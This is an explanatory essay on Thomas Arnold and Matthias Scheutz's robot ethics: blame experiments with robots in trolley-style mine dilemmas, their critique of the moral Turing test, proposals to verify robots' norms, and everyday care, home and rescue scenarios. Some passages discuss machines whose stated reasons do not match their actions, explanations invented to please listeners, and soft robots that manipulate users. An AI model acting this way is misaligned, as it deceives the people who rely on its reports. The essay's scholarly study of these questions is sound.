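# Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz's case for a robot ethics beyond moral dilemmas

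## Trolley experiments with robots, up to 2015

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argue that people should judge robots by how they act among people rather than by their verdicts in staged moral dilemmas. Both work at the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University, in Massachusetts. Arnold is an ethicist, and Scheutz, who directs the laboratory, is a computer scientist with doctorates in philosophy and in cognitive science and computer science. In 2016 they published an argument against the "moral Turing test", a proposed test that a machine passes if judges cannot tell its moral answers or actions from a human's. A year later, in "Beyond Moral Dilemmas", they called on researchers to study robots in a wider range of social situations. Before either paper appeared, both had co-authored a study that put a robot at the switch in a trolley problem.

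Their work belongs to two fields, human-robot interaction (HRI) and machine ethics. HRI is the study of how people and robots perceive, affect and work with each other. Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that take moral considerations into account when deciding what to do. Researchers in both fields rely heavily on the idea of a norm, a community's shared expectation about what one must, may or must not do in a given context. Norms sometimes conflict, and a moral dilemma is a situation in which every available choice violates some serious moral demand.

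The trolley problem is a family of dilemmas in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several others. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the runaway tram in a 1967 essay on abortion, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the problem its name and many of its variants. In the standard case, a trolley is heading towards five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their results, generally favour diverting it. Deontologists, who hold that some duties bind whatever the results, may object that the bystander would be killing someone who was in no danger. Around 2000, psychologists began using these cases to study how people make moral judgments. The cases were later applied to self-driving cars, since a car that cannot avoid a crash might have to "choose" whom to hit. Most studies of what people want such cars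 to do follow the trolley design, according to *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, and several of them suggest that people want human drivers and machines to make similar choices.

### The mining experiment

Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, was the lead author of *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), written with Scheutz, Arnold, John Voiklis and Corey Cusimano. They reported what they described as the first comparison of people's moral judgments about human and robot agents. The group ran two online experiments with 316 participants in total.

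The story takes place in a coal mine. The main character is a repairman for some participants and an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" for others, but the two versions are otherwise the same. While inspecting the rail system, the character notices four miners on a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train continues, it will hit a wall and kill all four. The character can save them by switching the train onto a side rail, where it will slow down but strike and kill a single miner, who is wearing a headset against the noise of a power tool.

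The researchers asked separately about permissibility (whether the agent may switch the train), wrongness and blame. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021), a later paper from the same line of work, explains why the distinction matters. People can judge what an agent should or may do before it acts, using only the norm and some knowledge of the context. Blame usually comes after the act and depends on whether the agent acted intentionally, could have prevented the outcome and had good reasons. Someone can therefore hold two agents to the same norm and still blame them differently for the same decision.

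According to Malle and colleagues' summary, participants in 2015 expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice one miner to save four, and they blamed the robot more than the human for declining to do so. Most participants thought the sacrifice was permissible for the human too, but they blamed the human more for sacrificing the miner than for doing nothing.

The evidence on permissibility was thin. Komatsu and colleagues went back to the data from the first experiment (127 responses) and found that 73.5% of participants thought the switch was permissible for the robot, compared with 65.4% for the human. With so few people, a gap of eight points could easily be chance (p = .36). If the agent made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about a third of the time. These figures alone do not establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that people apply "different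 moral norms" to humans and robots.

### Changing the robot's appearance

The 2015 participants read only a verbal description, so some might have pictured a "state-of-the-art robot" as a talking computer. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), by Malle, Scheutz, Voiklis and the designer Jodi Forlizzi, added comic-style drawings to the story. Arnold was not an author. The agent was a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary artificial intelligence, and the text describing the two robots was identical.

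In the first of three experiments, with 633 participants, people blamed the mechanical robot more for leaving the train alone (31.4 points on a sliding scale) than for switching it (24.0). They blamed the human far more for switching it (47.9) than for leaving it alone (27.8). The humanoid robot showed the same pattern as the human, but a direct comparison of the two robots was not statistically significant (p = .11), so this experiment is only weak evidence that the drawing made the difference. The asymmetry between human and robot disappeared when the researchers wrote that the agent would "direct the train toward the single miner" instead of "switch the train onto the side rail".

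The second experiment, with 941 participants, failed to replicate the result. People blamed every kind of agent, including the mechanical robot, more for acting than for not acting. Malle and Scheutz published the failure in full and ran a third experiment with 423 participants, in which the agent had to open a chute and drop a heavy cart onto the tracks. The asymmetry returned, but weakly. For the version without pictures, they report p = .031, which fits a one-sided test, while the usual two-sided test on the same figures gives about .06. The p-value for the mechanical robot with a picture was .08. None of the three experiments reproduced the difference in wrongness judgments that the group had found in 2015.

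Later work on appearance does not fully match the 2016 experiments, in which the mechanical robot was the one participants judged differently from the human. University of Helsinki researchers also used trolley-like stories with pictures. According to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception*, their participants judged decisions by humanoid robots to be less ethical than the same decisions by a human or a traditional-looking robot.

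### Replications to 2026

In 2016, Malle and Scheutz described the asymmetry more strongly than the 2015 abstract had, saying that people blame robots more for inaction than for action. The 2015 abstract compares the robot with the human but doesn't say which of the robot's two choices drew more blame. This weaker claim has held up much better.

Komatsu and colleagues ran the switch story in Japan with 503 participants and then the chute story in Japan and the United States together, analysing 712 Japanese and 422 American responses. The table sets their mean blame ratings beside those from 2016. (The second 2016 experiment is missing because its authors give only the gaps between action and inaction: 18.1 points for the human and 13.4 for the mechanical robot.)

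| Experiment | Robot acts | Human acts | Robot refrains | Human refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, 1: switch, mechanical robot, neutral wording | 24.0 | 47.9 | 31.4 | 27.8 |
| Malle and Scheutz, 3: chute, text only | 26.4 | 53.0 | 26.4 | 22.3 |
| Malle and Scheutz, 3: chute, picture of mechanical robot | 33.6 | 49.9 | 38.7 | 32.2 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, 1: switch, Japan | 36.3 | 38.3 | 30.4 | 22.0 |
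| Komatsu and colleagues, 2: chute, Japan and US | 42.4 | 41.2 | 23.7 | 14.3 |

In every row, people blamed the robot more than the human for refraining. In the 2016 rows, however, most of the asymmetry comes from people blaming the robot less than the human for acting. In the 2021 rows, they blamed the two about equally for acting and blamed the robot more only for refraining. The difference between the two sets of results is probably partly due to which participants were counted. Some participants reject the idea that a robot can be blamed, and many of them set the slider to zero, which lowers the robot's average blame for both choices. The 2016 means include these participants, whereas Komatsu and colleagues removed them before comparing blame.

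The effect is small. Komatsu and colleagues report that it averaged a quarter of a standard deviation across earlier American studies, which had more than 3,000 participants in total, and 0.15 standard deviations in their own two-country experiment. Among the American participants alone, the extra blame for a robot's inaction in that experiment was not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute partly to the smaller sample. The effect was clearer among participants who first said that intervening was permissible and then learned that the agent had done nothing. In both countries, they blamed the robot about 17 points more than the human. The researchers suggest that people can easily imagine themselves in the repairman's place and find reasons for his hesitation, but struggle to do the same for a robot.

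The claim about norms has less support, at least in the United States. In the chute story, 54.8% of American participants thought it permissible for the robot to act and 56.8% thought so for the human. Japanese participants did distinguish between the two, at 50.6% for the robot and 39.7% for the human. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, used the mine train story again with 1,002 American adults and found that the same share, 71.1%, considered the switch permissible for the repairman and for the robot. When asked what the agent should do, 78.7% said the robot should switch the train and 73.1% said the repairman should, a difference that was not significant. They also cite thirteen studies that Malle, Scheutz and five co-authors published in 2025, which found overall that people apply similar norms to humans and robots but blame humans less for choosing inaction. Chen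 and Xie's own experiment did not ask about blame.

When participants learned that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, the share who thought it should switch the train fell from 78.7% to 68.3%, even though the robot and the mine were the same.

Scheutz continued his dilemma research well after he and Arnold had begun to argue for a wider agenda. Besides the 2021 and 2025 papers, Scheutz and Malle used another trolley variant to study robots that might have to kill some people to save others. They aimed to find where people's expectations of humans and robots match and differ, so that the results could inform functional, moral and legal requirements for such machines. Arnold co-authored the 2015 paper but not these later ones.

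### What the judgments are evidence of

These experiments measure how observers judge a decision they have read about. The method is sound for that purpose because random assignment and near-identical texts allow a researcher to attribute a difference in blame to the agent. Komatsu and colleagues want to learn which norms and decision processes designers should build into robots, and how much those should vary between cultures. They say explicitly that they are not using the dilemma to find out whether ordinary people are utilitarians.

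Using these judgments to design a robot takes further argument, though, because a majority may be mistaken about what a robot ought to do. In the 2016 experiments, between 23% and 35.5% of participants also explicitly refused to treat the artificial agents as targets of blame, often because they saw them as machines carrying out human instructions. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found across nine studies that people did not want machines making such decisions, in part because machines lack a complete mind. A participant who answers "permissible" for the robot has picked the better of two options in a story where the robot already controls the switch, which does not mean the participant agrees that a robot should control it.

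The robot in the story also has all the abilities an engineer would have to worry about. It sees the four miners, predicts correctly what the train will do on either track, and knows that its only options are to switch the train or not. No participant watched a robot do any of this, and the researchers did not set out to test whether one could.

Malle and Scheutz call what a robot would need "moral competence". In their 2016 paper they contrast it with the view that nobody should build machines able to harm people. They reason that if increasingly autonomous robots are coming anyway, as some argue, engineers need to equip them to avoid unnecessary harm. Voiklis and Malle describe this competence in humans. People have to learn norms, store them and recall the relevant ones; judge behaviour by them; use them to make decisions; and communicate about them, which includes justifying themselves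 and apologising. The mining experiments address part of this list, since they indicate which norms people would hold a robot to and how they would blame it for a violation. Someone would have to examine a particular robot to learn whether it can recognise that a norm applies, act on it and give a truthful account of what it did.

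## The 2016 argument against judging robots by their moral answers

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted it to ethics in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). They wanted to avoid disagreement about ethical standards, since anyone who grades a machine's moral answers first has to decide whose standards to use. In their moral Turing test, judges talk to a human and a machine only about morality. If the judges cannot identify the machine more often than chance, the machine counts as a moral agent.

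A test like this favours good talkers, so Allen and his co-authors sketched a version about conduct, in which the judge reads paired descriptions of what a human and a machine did, without details that would identify either. But a machine could fail this version by behaving consistently better than the human, because judges might recognise it that way. In the "comparative" moral Turing test, the judge instead decides whether one of the two acted less morally, and the machine passes unless the judge picks it as the less moral one.

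Nobody had worked out the moral Turing test in detail when Arnold and Scheutz published *Against the moral Turing test* (2016). They grant that its inventors introduced it carefully and with warnings, but they object that researchers kept returning to it when discussing what to demand of autonomous systems. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, for example, had used it in 2015 to discuss social robots.

### Objections to the test

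A machine passes a moral Turing test by resembling a person, and Arnold and Scheutz think imitation is the wrong basis for a moral evaluation because it leaves the judges open to deception. In 2016 this was mostly a worry about future machines. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants hold five-minute conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. The participants picked GPT-4.5, which was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, as the human 73% of the time. They picked GPT-4o, a baseline in the same study, 21% of the time, slightly less than the 23% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The scores probably reflect how well a system plays a character rather than how well it reasons, since few people would conclude that ELIZA reasons better than GPT-4o. A hospital thinking of buying a robot would therefore learn very little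 about it from such a score.

Arnold and Scheutz also object that the judges never see the machine's reasoning. A robot might fetch the correct medicine because it has learned that the correct bottle is usually on the left, and it would appear to behave faultlessly until someone rearranged the shelf.

Asking the machine for its reasons does not solve this. Arnold and Scheutz also object that the reasons a machine states may not match what it does. There is now some evidence of such a mismatch in language models. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests given to these models, cites a study in which Nunes and colleagues found a systematic gap between the moral principles models state and the judgments they make about particular cases.

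The remaining objection is that people may reasonably demand more of a machine than of a human. A rescue robot strong enough to lift a beam off someone has no excuse for leaving it there, even if a person would be excused for being too weak to move it. A judge who compares the robot with a human could still pass it. The comparative test allows a machine to be better than a person, which partly answers the complaint about imitation, but it still passes any machine that is no worse.

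### Dilemmas without an agreed answer

Arnold and Scheutz's case against dilemmas is part of this larger argument. Moral dilemmas lack the kind of agreed answer that lets an examiner mark a sum. The right answer may also differ for a robot and a human. They cite the 2015 mining experiment for this point, but it is weak support because its evidence on permissibility was thin.

They also cite Robohub's reader poll about a self-driving car, which opened in June 2014 with *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* Readers had to imagine riding alone in the car on a single-lane mountain road. A child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance to a tunnel. The car can drive on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill the passenger.

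The Open Roboethics Institute, the think tank behind the poll, published the results under the same title. Of just over 110 respondents, 64% said the car should drive on and 36% said it should swerve. About 48% found the question easy, 28% moderately difficult and 24% difficult. The share who found it easy was similar in both groups, at 47% of those who chose driving on and about 51% of those who chose swerving. Respondents also disagreed about who should make such decisions, with 44% naming the passenger, 33% lawmakers and only 12% the manufacturer or designer.

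The respondents were readers of a robotics site who chose to answer, and 93 of them were men, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the public thinks. They are still enough for Arnold and Scheutz's purpose, because if half of each camp finds the question easy, feeling sure of an answer is no sign that other people share it. Some respondents rejected the set-up. In the Open Roboethics Institute's *Results*, a follow-up post on people's reasons, the organisers report that 14% of those who chose swerving gave no reason for it and instead said that the car should be able to slow down in time.

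### Verification

Arnold and Scheutz want designers to replace the test with what they call verification, which means checking a system's whole process from perception to action as well as its outputs. The system must represent its norms explicitly and use them to make decisions, so that someone inspecting its reasoning can reliably predict what it will do.

Their example is a robot that cares for patients, rescues people or tutors children. Someone asks it why it acted as it did and what it would have done in other circumstances. A judge in a moral Turing test would only consider whether the reply sounded like a decent person's, while a verifier would check whether it describes the process that produced the action. Suppose a tutoring robot refuses to give a pupil the answer and explains that it would have given it after two failed attempts. If the explanation is true, the verifier should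 be able to find that condition in the program and watch the robot give the answer after the second failure. An explanation made up afterwards to please the listener would probably fail both checks.

Arnold and Scheutz raise three objections to their own proposal. A robot that works among people may be too complex to verify fully. The demand for verification may rest on a fantasy of total control over machines. And a robot that follows explicit rules may apply one where any sensible person would see that it does not fit. They concede that verification is challenging but consider it essential for robots in critical roles.

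*Feats without Heroes* (2016), which Scheutz and Arnold published the same year, helps to answer the worries about control and obtuseness. They assume there that a robot will often have to act quickly on incomplete information. With perfect information, it could calculate which action had the highest expected benefit. Without it, they argue, the robot needs norms to fall back on, and they propose writing each norm in this form:

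C → (¬){O, P}{α, σ}

In a context C, the robot is or is not (¬) obliged (O) or permitted (P) to perform an action α or uphold a state of affairs σ. A care-home example shows why Scheutz and Arnold separate actions from states. A resident in severe pain asks the robot for a painkiller a few hours early. The robot may not dispense medication without the physician's direct consent. The physician, who is away for another two hours, has said an early dose would do no harm but has not authorised one. One norm obliges the robot to keep the resident out of extreme distress, which is a state, and another forbids one of the actions that would achieve it. The robot may still take other actions, such as comforting the resident. Designers can also rank the norms for a given context, and Scheutz and Arnold suggest that relief from agony may outweigh the rule about consent.

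A robot built this way would be less obtuse than one with a single fixed rule, provided someone had described the right contexts in advance. Scheutz and Arnold acknowledge that their format does not determine which norms a robot should have or how to rank them, and they leave much of that to public policy. An engineer could therefore verify that a robot had followed its norms perfectly without knowing whether those norms were good.

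Much of *Feats without Heroes* concerns robots that do more than duty would require of a person. In one scenario, a robot is repairing a road when a child runs after a ball into the path of a car that cannot stop in time. If a human worker risked her life to stop the car, people would call her a hero, and philosophers would call the act supererogatory, meaning good but beyond the call of duty. The robot presumably has no fear of death and no family depending on it. It might also be able to remove one of its own limbs and use it as a tool, or keep partly working while the car crushed it almost completely. Scheutz and Arnold suggest that what is heroic for a person may simply be the best available action for a robot. They would rather not call the robot a hero, because awe could make the people around it too deferential. Bystanders might also copy a robot like the one in another scenario, which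 jumps onto a subway track to lift a fallen passenger to safety.

This is a better reason than the data from the mining dilemma for thinking that the right answer can differ between a robot and a human, because it is based on what each can do and stands to lose. The scenarios are still as artificial as the runaway mine train, but Scheutz and Arnold use them to work out what a robot would need to represent rather than to grade anyone's answers.

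### Dilemmas as benchmarks

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), the philosopher Travis LaCroix makes a more detailed case against using dilemmas to score machines. Machine learning engineers compare systems on benchmarks, which combine a dataset with a metric. An image recognition benchmark might use labelled photographs and measure the share of labels a program gets right. LaCroix considers what happens when researchers use the Moral Machine experiment as a benchmark. In this online game, people from around the world decided whom a self-driving car should spare, producing nearly 40 million data points by the time the results appeared. A car's program would score well by choosing what most players chose, so the benchmark would measure agreement with a survey. Three of the Moral Machine researchers later co-wrote a proposal to automate ethical decisions by aggregating such votes.

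LaCroix calls it a category mistake to judge machines by their answers to moral dilemmas. Philosophers vary the details of a dilemma until people's intuitions change, then look for the detail that made the difference. They learn that if people have certain intuitions about these cases, a particular principle explains why. On this view, dilemmas are designed to have no right answer, so there is no standard for marking a machine's answers. The one exception LaCroix allows is that dilemmas could validate a machine if people had already established the correct moral theory.

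Someone who denies that there are objective moral facts might reply that public opinion is the best measure available. LaCroix accepts public opinion as a measure of social acceptability but objects when researchers present it as a measure of ethics. He also worries about what companies will do with a benchmark that lets them call a car "ethical". LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, go further and argue that no benchmark for ethics is possible. They want researchers to talk about values, because researchers would then have to say whose values they mean.

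Researchers still judge machines by their answers to moral dilemmas. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), which compares language models on many versions of the trolley problem, calls such dilemmas "ideal for evaluating value alignment", partly because they offer two options and come with data on human consensus. But these features can distort the answers. When Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, added time pressure and a non-binary option to a survey about self-driving cars, they got different results.

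Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends dilemmas as tools for isolating what matters morally. He uses an analogy with the ideal gas law to answer the common objection that cars will never face a real trolley problem. No real gas is ideal, but physicists still use the law to understand how pressure, volume and temperature are related in real gases. In the same way, an idealised case can show how one feature of an action affects whether it is permissible.

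Keeling gives two cases against the claim that a self-driving car should aim only to minimise harm. If only the amount of harm mattered, a surgeon would have to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people think this is plainly wrong, although most accept that a trolley driver may steer towards one person to avoid killing five. In the second case, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians, and the car could save them by accelerating into the motorcyclist. It seems permissible for the car to brake instead, even though more people will die. If so, something besides the amount of harm matters, perhaps the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

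Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids had objected that real crashes involve risk, whereas the outcomes in trolley cases are certain. Keeling replies with the standard model of decisions under risk, in which the car should choose the action that maximises

Σ cr(ωᵢ) × u(xᵢ).

Each ωᵢ is a way the world might be (the pedestrian steps out, or stays on the pavement), cr(ωᵢ) is the probability the car assigns to it, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of what would then result from the action. Trolley cases can help to settle what belongs in u, though not the probabilities, and the car needs u whether or not the outcome is certain. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, acknowledges that philosophers still disagree about how useful the comparison is. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, uses it constructively, assuming that one should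 divert the trolley and arguing that cars still should not swerve if doing so puts others at risk.

Keeling concedes that a set of verdicts on trolley cases would make a poor decision procedure for a car, which is the use Arnold and Scheutz most object to. The car may lack information about how many people are in its path or how likely each is to survive, and it probably runs on neural networks instead of explicit rules. Keeling wants philosophers and engineers to use the cases earlier, while they are deciding what the car should take into account. Arnold and Scheutz could accept this, since the norms used in verification have to come from somewhere.

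There is still disagreement about whether these cases have answers. Keeling's argument works only if people can trust their verdict on the surgeon case, and they largely agree on that one. This suggests that dilemmas have a modest use as tests. If a medical robot endorsed killing the patient, its makers would have a good reason to keep it out of hospitals. Rejecting the idea would show very little, because the robot might have learned the correct reply to a famous example.

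### Language models take the test

When Arnold and Scheutz argued against the test in 2016, no machine was close to passing it. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues tried a version of it on GPT-4 in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). A representative sample of 299 US adults read moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4 and rated their quality without knowing the source. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness. This result is consistent with GPT-4 passing the test by Allen, Varner and Zinser's comparative standard.

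The participants then learned that some of the evaluations came from a computer and tried to say which. They did better than chance, so GPT-4 failed the original test. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's evaluations because they seemed better than the humans'. Allen and colleagues had proposed the comparative version because a machine could fail the original test in this way. Aharoni and colleagues also warn that people who are this impressed may accept harmful moral guidance uncritically.

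Later results are consistent with this. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a study in which participants rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than that of a representative American sample, and even that of an expert ethicist. Earlier work had found a correlation of .95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's ratings.

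These studies show that language models can write moral prose that people find convincing. They do not address most of Arnold and Scheutz's objections, because the participants saw only finished text and the models did not have to act on it. The scenarios may also make the task too easy. A short vignette usually mentions only what matters morally, so the model does not have to pick it out from irrelevant details. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) therefore tested six models on both traditional dilemmas and novel scenarios designed to require moral sensitivity.

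By 2026, others were making similar criticisms of moral tests for language models. In *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues describe a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. They propose some evaluations to expose imitation and others to confirm competence. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar propose assessing whether a model's moral reasoning is reasonable and consistent. But the philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn defended the moral Turing test in *The Moral Turing Test: a defense* (2024) and answered a critic the following year.

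### Verifying a learned model

The newer evaluations are more demanding than a moral Turing test, but they still infer a model's competence from its outputs. Verification in Arnold and Scheutz's sense requires norms that an engineer can find and read, and a large language model has no list of them. Its verdicts and its explanations of those verdicts both come from billions of numerical parameters adjusted during training. If asked what it would have done under different circumstances, it produces more text, which someone must check against its behaviour. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside these models, can recover parts of the process, but nobody can yet trace all of it from input to action.

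Engineers could instead prove mathematically that part of a system meets its specification, a method called formal verification. In *Feats without Heroes*, Scheutz and Arnold favour a hybrid in which a robot learns from its sensory inputs while explicit principles determine which actions are morally correct. Engineers might then verify the explicit part. Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster proposed something similar in 2016 for systems that must choose the least unethical of several bad options. LaCroix objects that this presupposes knowing which option is least unethical, which a proof cannot establish.

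The learned part would remain a problem, because a norm only helps if the robot recognises that it applies. In 2018 a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. According to LaCroix, the system apparently kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object, and its software made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. A proof that the car would always brake for anything it classified as a pedestrian would not have protected her.

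## The 2017 paper and its three everyday scenarios

In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* (2017), Arnold and Scheutz describe three areas of HRI ethics that they think can be overlooked in debates about killer robots and sex robots: how people respond to a robot's body, whose interests are involved when someone talks to a robot, and how groups that include a robot make decisions. Researchers had already studied robots that cheat or object to a command, and whether people are more honest with a robot nearby. Arnold and Scheutz want such work to continue, but they point out that much of it involved one person and one robot for a short time, often with a task to complete. They also want researchers to study how robots affect families, care homes and teams over longer periods.

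Arnold and Scheutz never discuss trolley problems in the paper, although its title suggests an attack on them. They cite the 2015 mining experiment without criticism, as research that used "realistic and morally charged scenarios". They also complain that Teslas were already on the road with no ethical provision for minimising harm in critical situations, a concern close to that of people who apply trolley cases to cars. In the conclusion, they object to relying on "overly individualized scenarios, with thin articulations of embodiment and social interests" to anticipate the problems that robots will bring. That description fits the mine train story, which contains almost nothing about the robot's body or its relationship with the miners, but it also fits many experiments that involve no dilemma.

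### The home robot and the upset child

In the first scenario, a domestic robot works in a family's living room. It can pat people on the shoulder and give high fives, and its designers made it play the company's jingle during high fives or when someone touches it and looks happy. A child playing a hand-clapping game with the robot makes a mistake as the game speeds up, and pushes the robot in frustration. The parent angrily yanks the child away. The robot detects the child's distress, puts a game on its chest screen and motions for the child to sit in its warm lap.

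Posed as a forced choice, the question would be whether the robot should comfort the child or stay out of it. Arnold and Scheutz most want to know how the relationships between child, parent and robot will develop, which neither answer would cover. A child who gets a game and a warm seat after every scolding might learn to go to the robot instead of making up with the parent. The jingle is a separate problem, because the company has attached its brand to the family's happy moments. Arnold and Scheutz ask where designing for engagement ends and manipulating people's vulnerabilities begins.

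Arnold and Scheutz had some early evidence that a robot's physical presence matters. A survey of experiments by Li found that robots were more persuasive and engaging in the room than on a screen, whereas people regarded robots and virtual agents similarly when both were on a screen. Another study found that touching a robot could arouse people in ways they may not have expected or noticed. Neither result shows how a child would be affected by a robot patting them on the shoulder for a year.

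Arnold and Scheutz therefore want research that goes beyond the "one-shot lab visit", in real homes where possible. Researchers could vary the robot's physical cues and test how best to distract a child or help the child reconnect with other people in the room. The second test is more useful here, because a robot that excels at distraction might make the family's problem worse.

They wrote about touch at more length in *The Tactile Ethics of Soft Robotics* (2017), where they warn that robots whose bodies invite touch may manipulate, deceive or harm people. According to the publisher's summary, *Designing soft robots* (2017), they discuss one-directional emotional bonds and use sex robots as an example. In the paper's abstract, they recommend that designers balance tactile engagement against emotional manipulation, model intimacy on a bond with a tool instead of a person, and deflect users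 from destructive behaviour that soft bodies could encourage. The warm lap seems to go against the advice about tools, since a child associates a lap with a parent or grandparent.

In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz doubt that anyone can treat sex robots as a separate category. A robot that bathes someone, helps them up after a fall or sits beside them while they sleep also depends on trust and has access to a vulnerable body.

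Scheutz later tested one of the home robot's gestures. In *A Touching Connection*, Law, Malle and Scheutz ran three online studies in which people watched short videos of a robot that either did or did not touch a person on the shoulder. Participants rated their trust in the robot on a scale with several dimensions, including capability and reliability, which is more informative than a single trust score. However, they only watched the robot on video and were not touched themselves.

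### The senior-centre robot and the secret

In the second scenario, a robot brings food, books and blankets to residents in the common area of a senior centre and keeps them company. One resident has started talking to it at length about their life and feelings, and relies on it to remember earlier conversations. Staff have noticed that the resident's mood has improved. They also depend on the robot to report obvious physical distress or erratic behaviour, and it has to enforce the centre's rules.

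The resident has recently been bringing in sugary food, which their family and medical providers had asked the centre to keep from them. Other residents have noticed the food and the long conversations, and some want more time with the robot. One evening the resident asks the robot to stay late and discuss a private matter about their health and treatment. The resident wants it kept confidential and feels that only the robot will listen.

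The resident wants a confidant, while the staff want to hear about problems. The family and doctors have an interest in the resident's health, and the other residents want a turn with the robot. The resident's own interests may also conflict. Arnold and Scheutz point out that the resident, when feeling more secure and reflective, might want to strengthen some of the relationships that the secret would bypass.

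A choice between keeping the secret and reporting it leaves out what the robot could do before hearing it. Arnold and Scheutz suggest that the robot might do better to state the limits of its confidentiality, even if this disappoints the resident. It might also have to withdraw from the conversation so that people can represent their own interests. Before that, designers have to decide whether the robot should retain what it hears or only listen. A robot that kept no record would protect the resident's privacy but could not remember the earlier conversations the resident values.

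Arnold and Scheutz describe a case in which competing interests are easier to reconcile. Demiris worked with occupational therapists on a vehicle that child patients learn to steer. A child's immediate interest is for the vehicle to avoid obstacles automatically, but the therapist wants the child to get better at steering, so the system can withhold some help. The child can understand this and still benefit. At the senior centre, by contrast, explaining how the robot works would not settle whose interest comes first.

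Arnold and Scheutz propose a study that would introduce appeals to different interests into one-on-one conversations and track how people's expectations of the robot change. Because they think it would be unethical to experiment on the vulnerable people such robots are supposed to support, they suggest using other participants, in situations where those participants "feel compelled to voluntarily disclose" information they do not want to share with others. An ethics board would probably ask how voluntary that disclosure is. The results also might not apply well to vulnerable people, since a healthy volunteer has less reason than a lonely resident to treat a robot as the only one who listens.

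The scenario also works as a moral dilemma between confidentiality and care. Suppose the robot explains that it cannot promise secrecy, but the resident, who is used to confiding in it, still tells it that they have stopped taking their medication. The robot must now tell someone or stay silent. Arnold and Scheutz say that the situation calls for negotiation more than a solution, and that perhaps no interest will be perfectly upheld, which is close to the definition of a dilemma. They describe ways to avoid the choice but give no rule for making it. A year earlier, in the similar case of the early painkiller, they had at least suggested that relief from agony might outweigh the rule about consent.

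### The rescue robot and its team

After a severe flood, a few National Guard members and some civilian volunteers patrol neighbourhoods together for days or even weeks. Their robot can move through water and over land, talk to them and receive information over a network. When team members find a stranded person or pet, or a building under threat, they shout to the others. One Guard member leads the team, but she needs everyone's reports to make a plan. The robot often receives information that contradicts these reports, for example about which area needs attention first.

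In their only contrast with self-driving cars, Arnold and Scheutz say that this scenario, unlike most discussions of the ethics of such cars, has to include actual ethical reasoning and debate. The robot takes part in the debate, or at least works in the middle of it.

A forced choice between two flooded streets would leave out how the team makes its decision. Arnold and Scheutz distinguish the best decision for the team now from the best way to make good decisions in future. The robot might contradict a volunteer and be right, and the team might save a family as a result. But if the volunteer then stops reporting what he sees, the team may miss the next house. The robot has no formal rank, but the team may start treating it as an authority if it keeps being right. Arnold and Scheutz ask when the robot should assert its information and whether doing so would give it that authority.

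A rule about whom to obey would help if two people gave the robot incompatible orders, but it would not help much when only the robot has information the group needs for its discussion.

Their proposed study would give groups a complex puzzle, perhaps like an escape-room game. The group might have to "get across the ravine together" while pursuing relational goals, such as getting to know one another. Researchers would record how the group deliberated and decided, and how its members rated the robot. This looks easier to arrange than months of observation in people's homes, but a single afternoon would not be enough, because Arnold and Scheutz want to see how people and robots learn to work together over many situations.

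### Longer studies and different measures

HRI researchers often measure whether participants like or trust a robot. At the senior centre, the right conversation might leave the resident liking the robot less, so Arnold and Scheutz do not want rapport to be a goal in itself. They also want researchers to record how people treat each other after interacting with a robot. In the home scenario, that would mean watching the parent and child after the robot has stopped playing.

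Arnold and Scheutz call on researchers to reconsider how long studies last. A standard session might take 30 minutes, but some reactions could appear sooner and others only after the participant has gone home. They acknowledge that following participants for longer is difficult in practice.

Arnold and Scheutz also question what researchers compare a robot with. A news story had raised alarm about iPal, a robot that could keep children occupied for hours. Arnold and Scheutz ask what would happen if the relevant comparison were a tablet instead of a babysitter. Even if iPal seems inadequate compared with a babysitter, it may seem quite good compared with a tablet.

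The comparison with a babysitter assumes that the robot is taking over a person's job. Arnold and Scheutz want designers to consider robots that complement people's efforts, perhaps in a peripheral role. A robot could also help by disagreeing with a group and correcting a mistaken belief. On this view, the rescue team can work with its robot without treating it as another member.

### Norms and gradual harm

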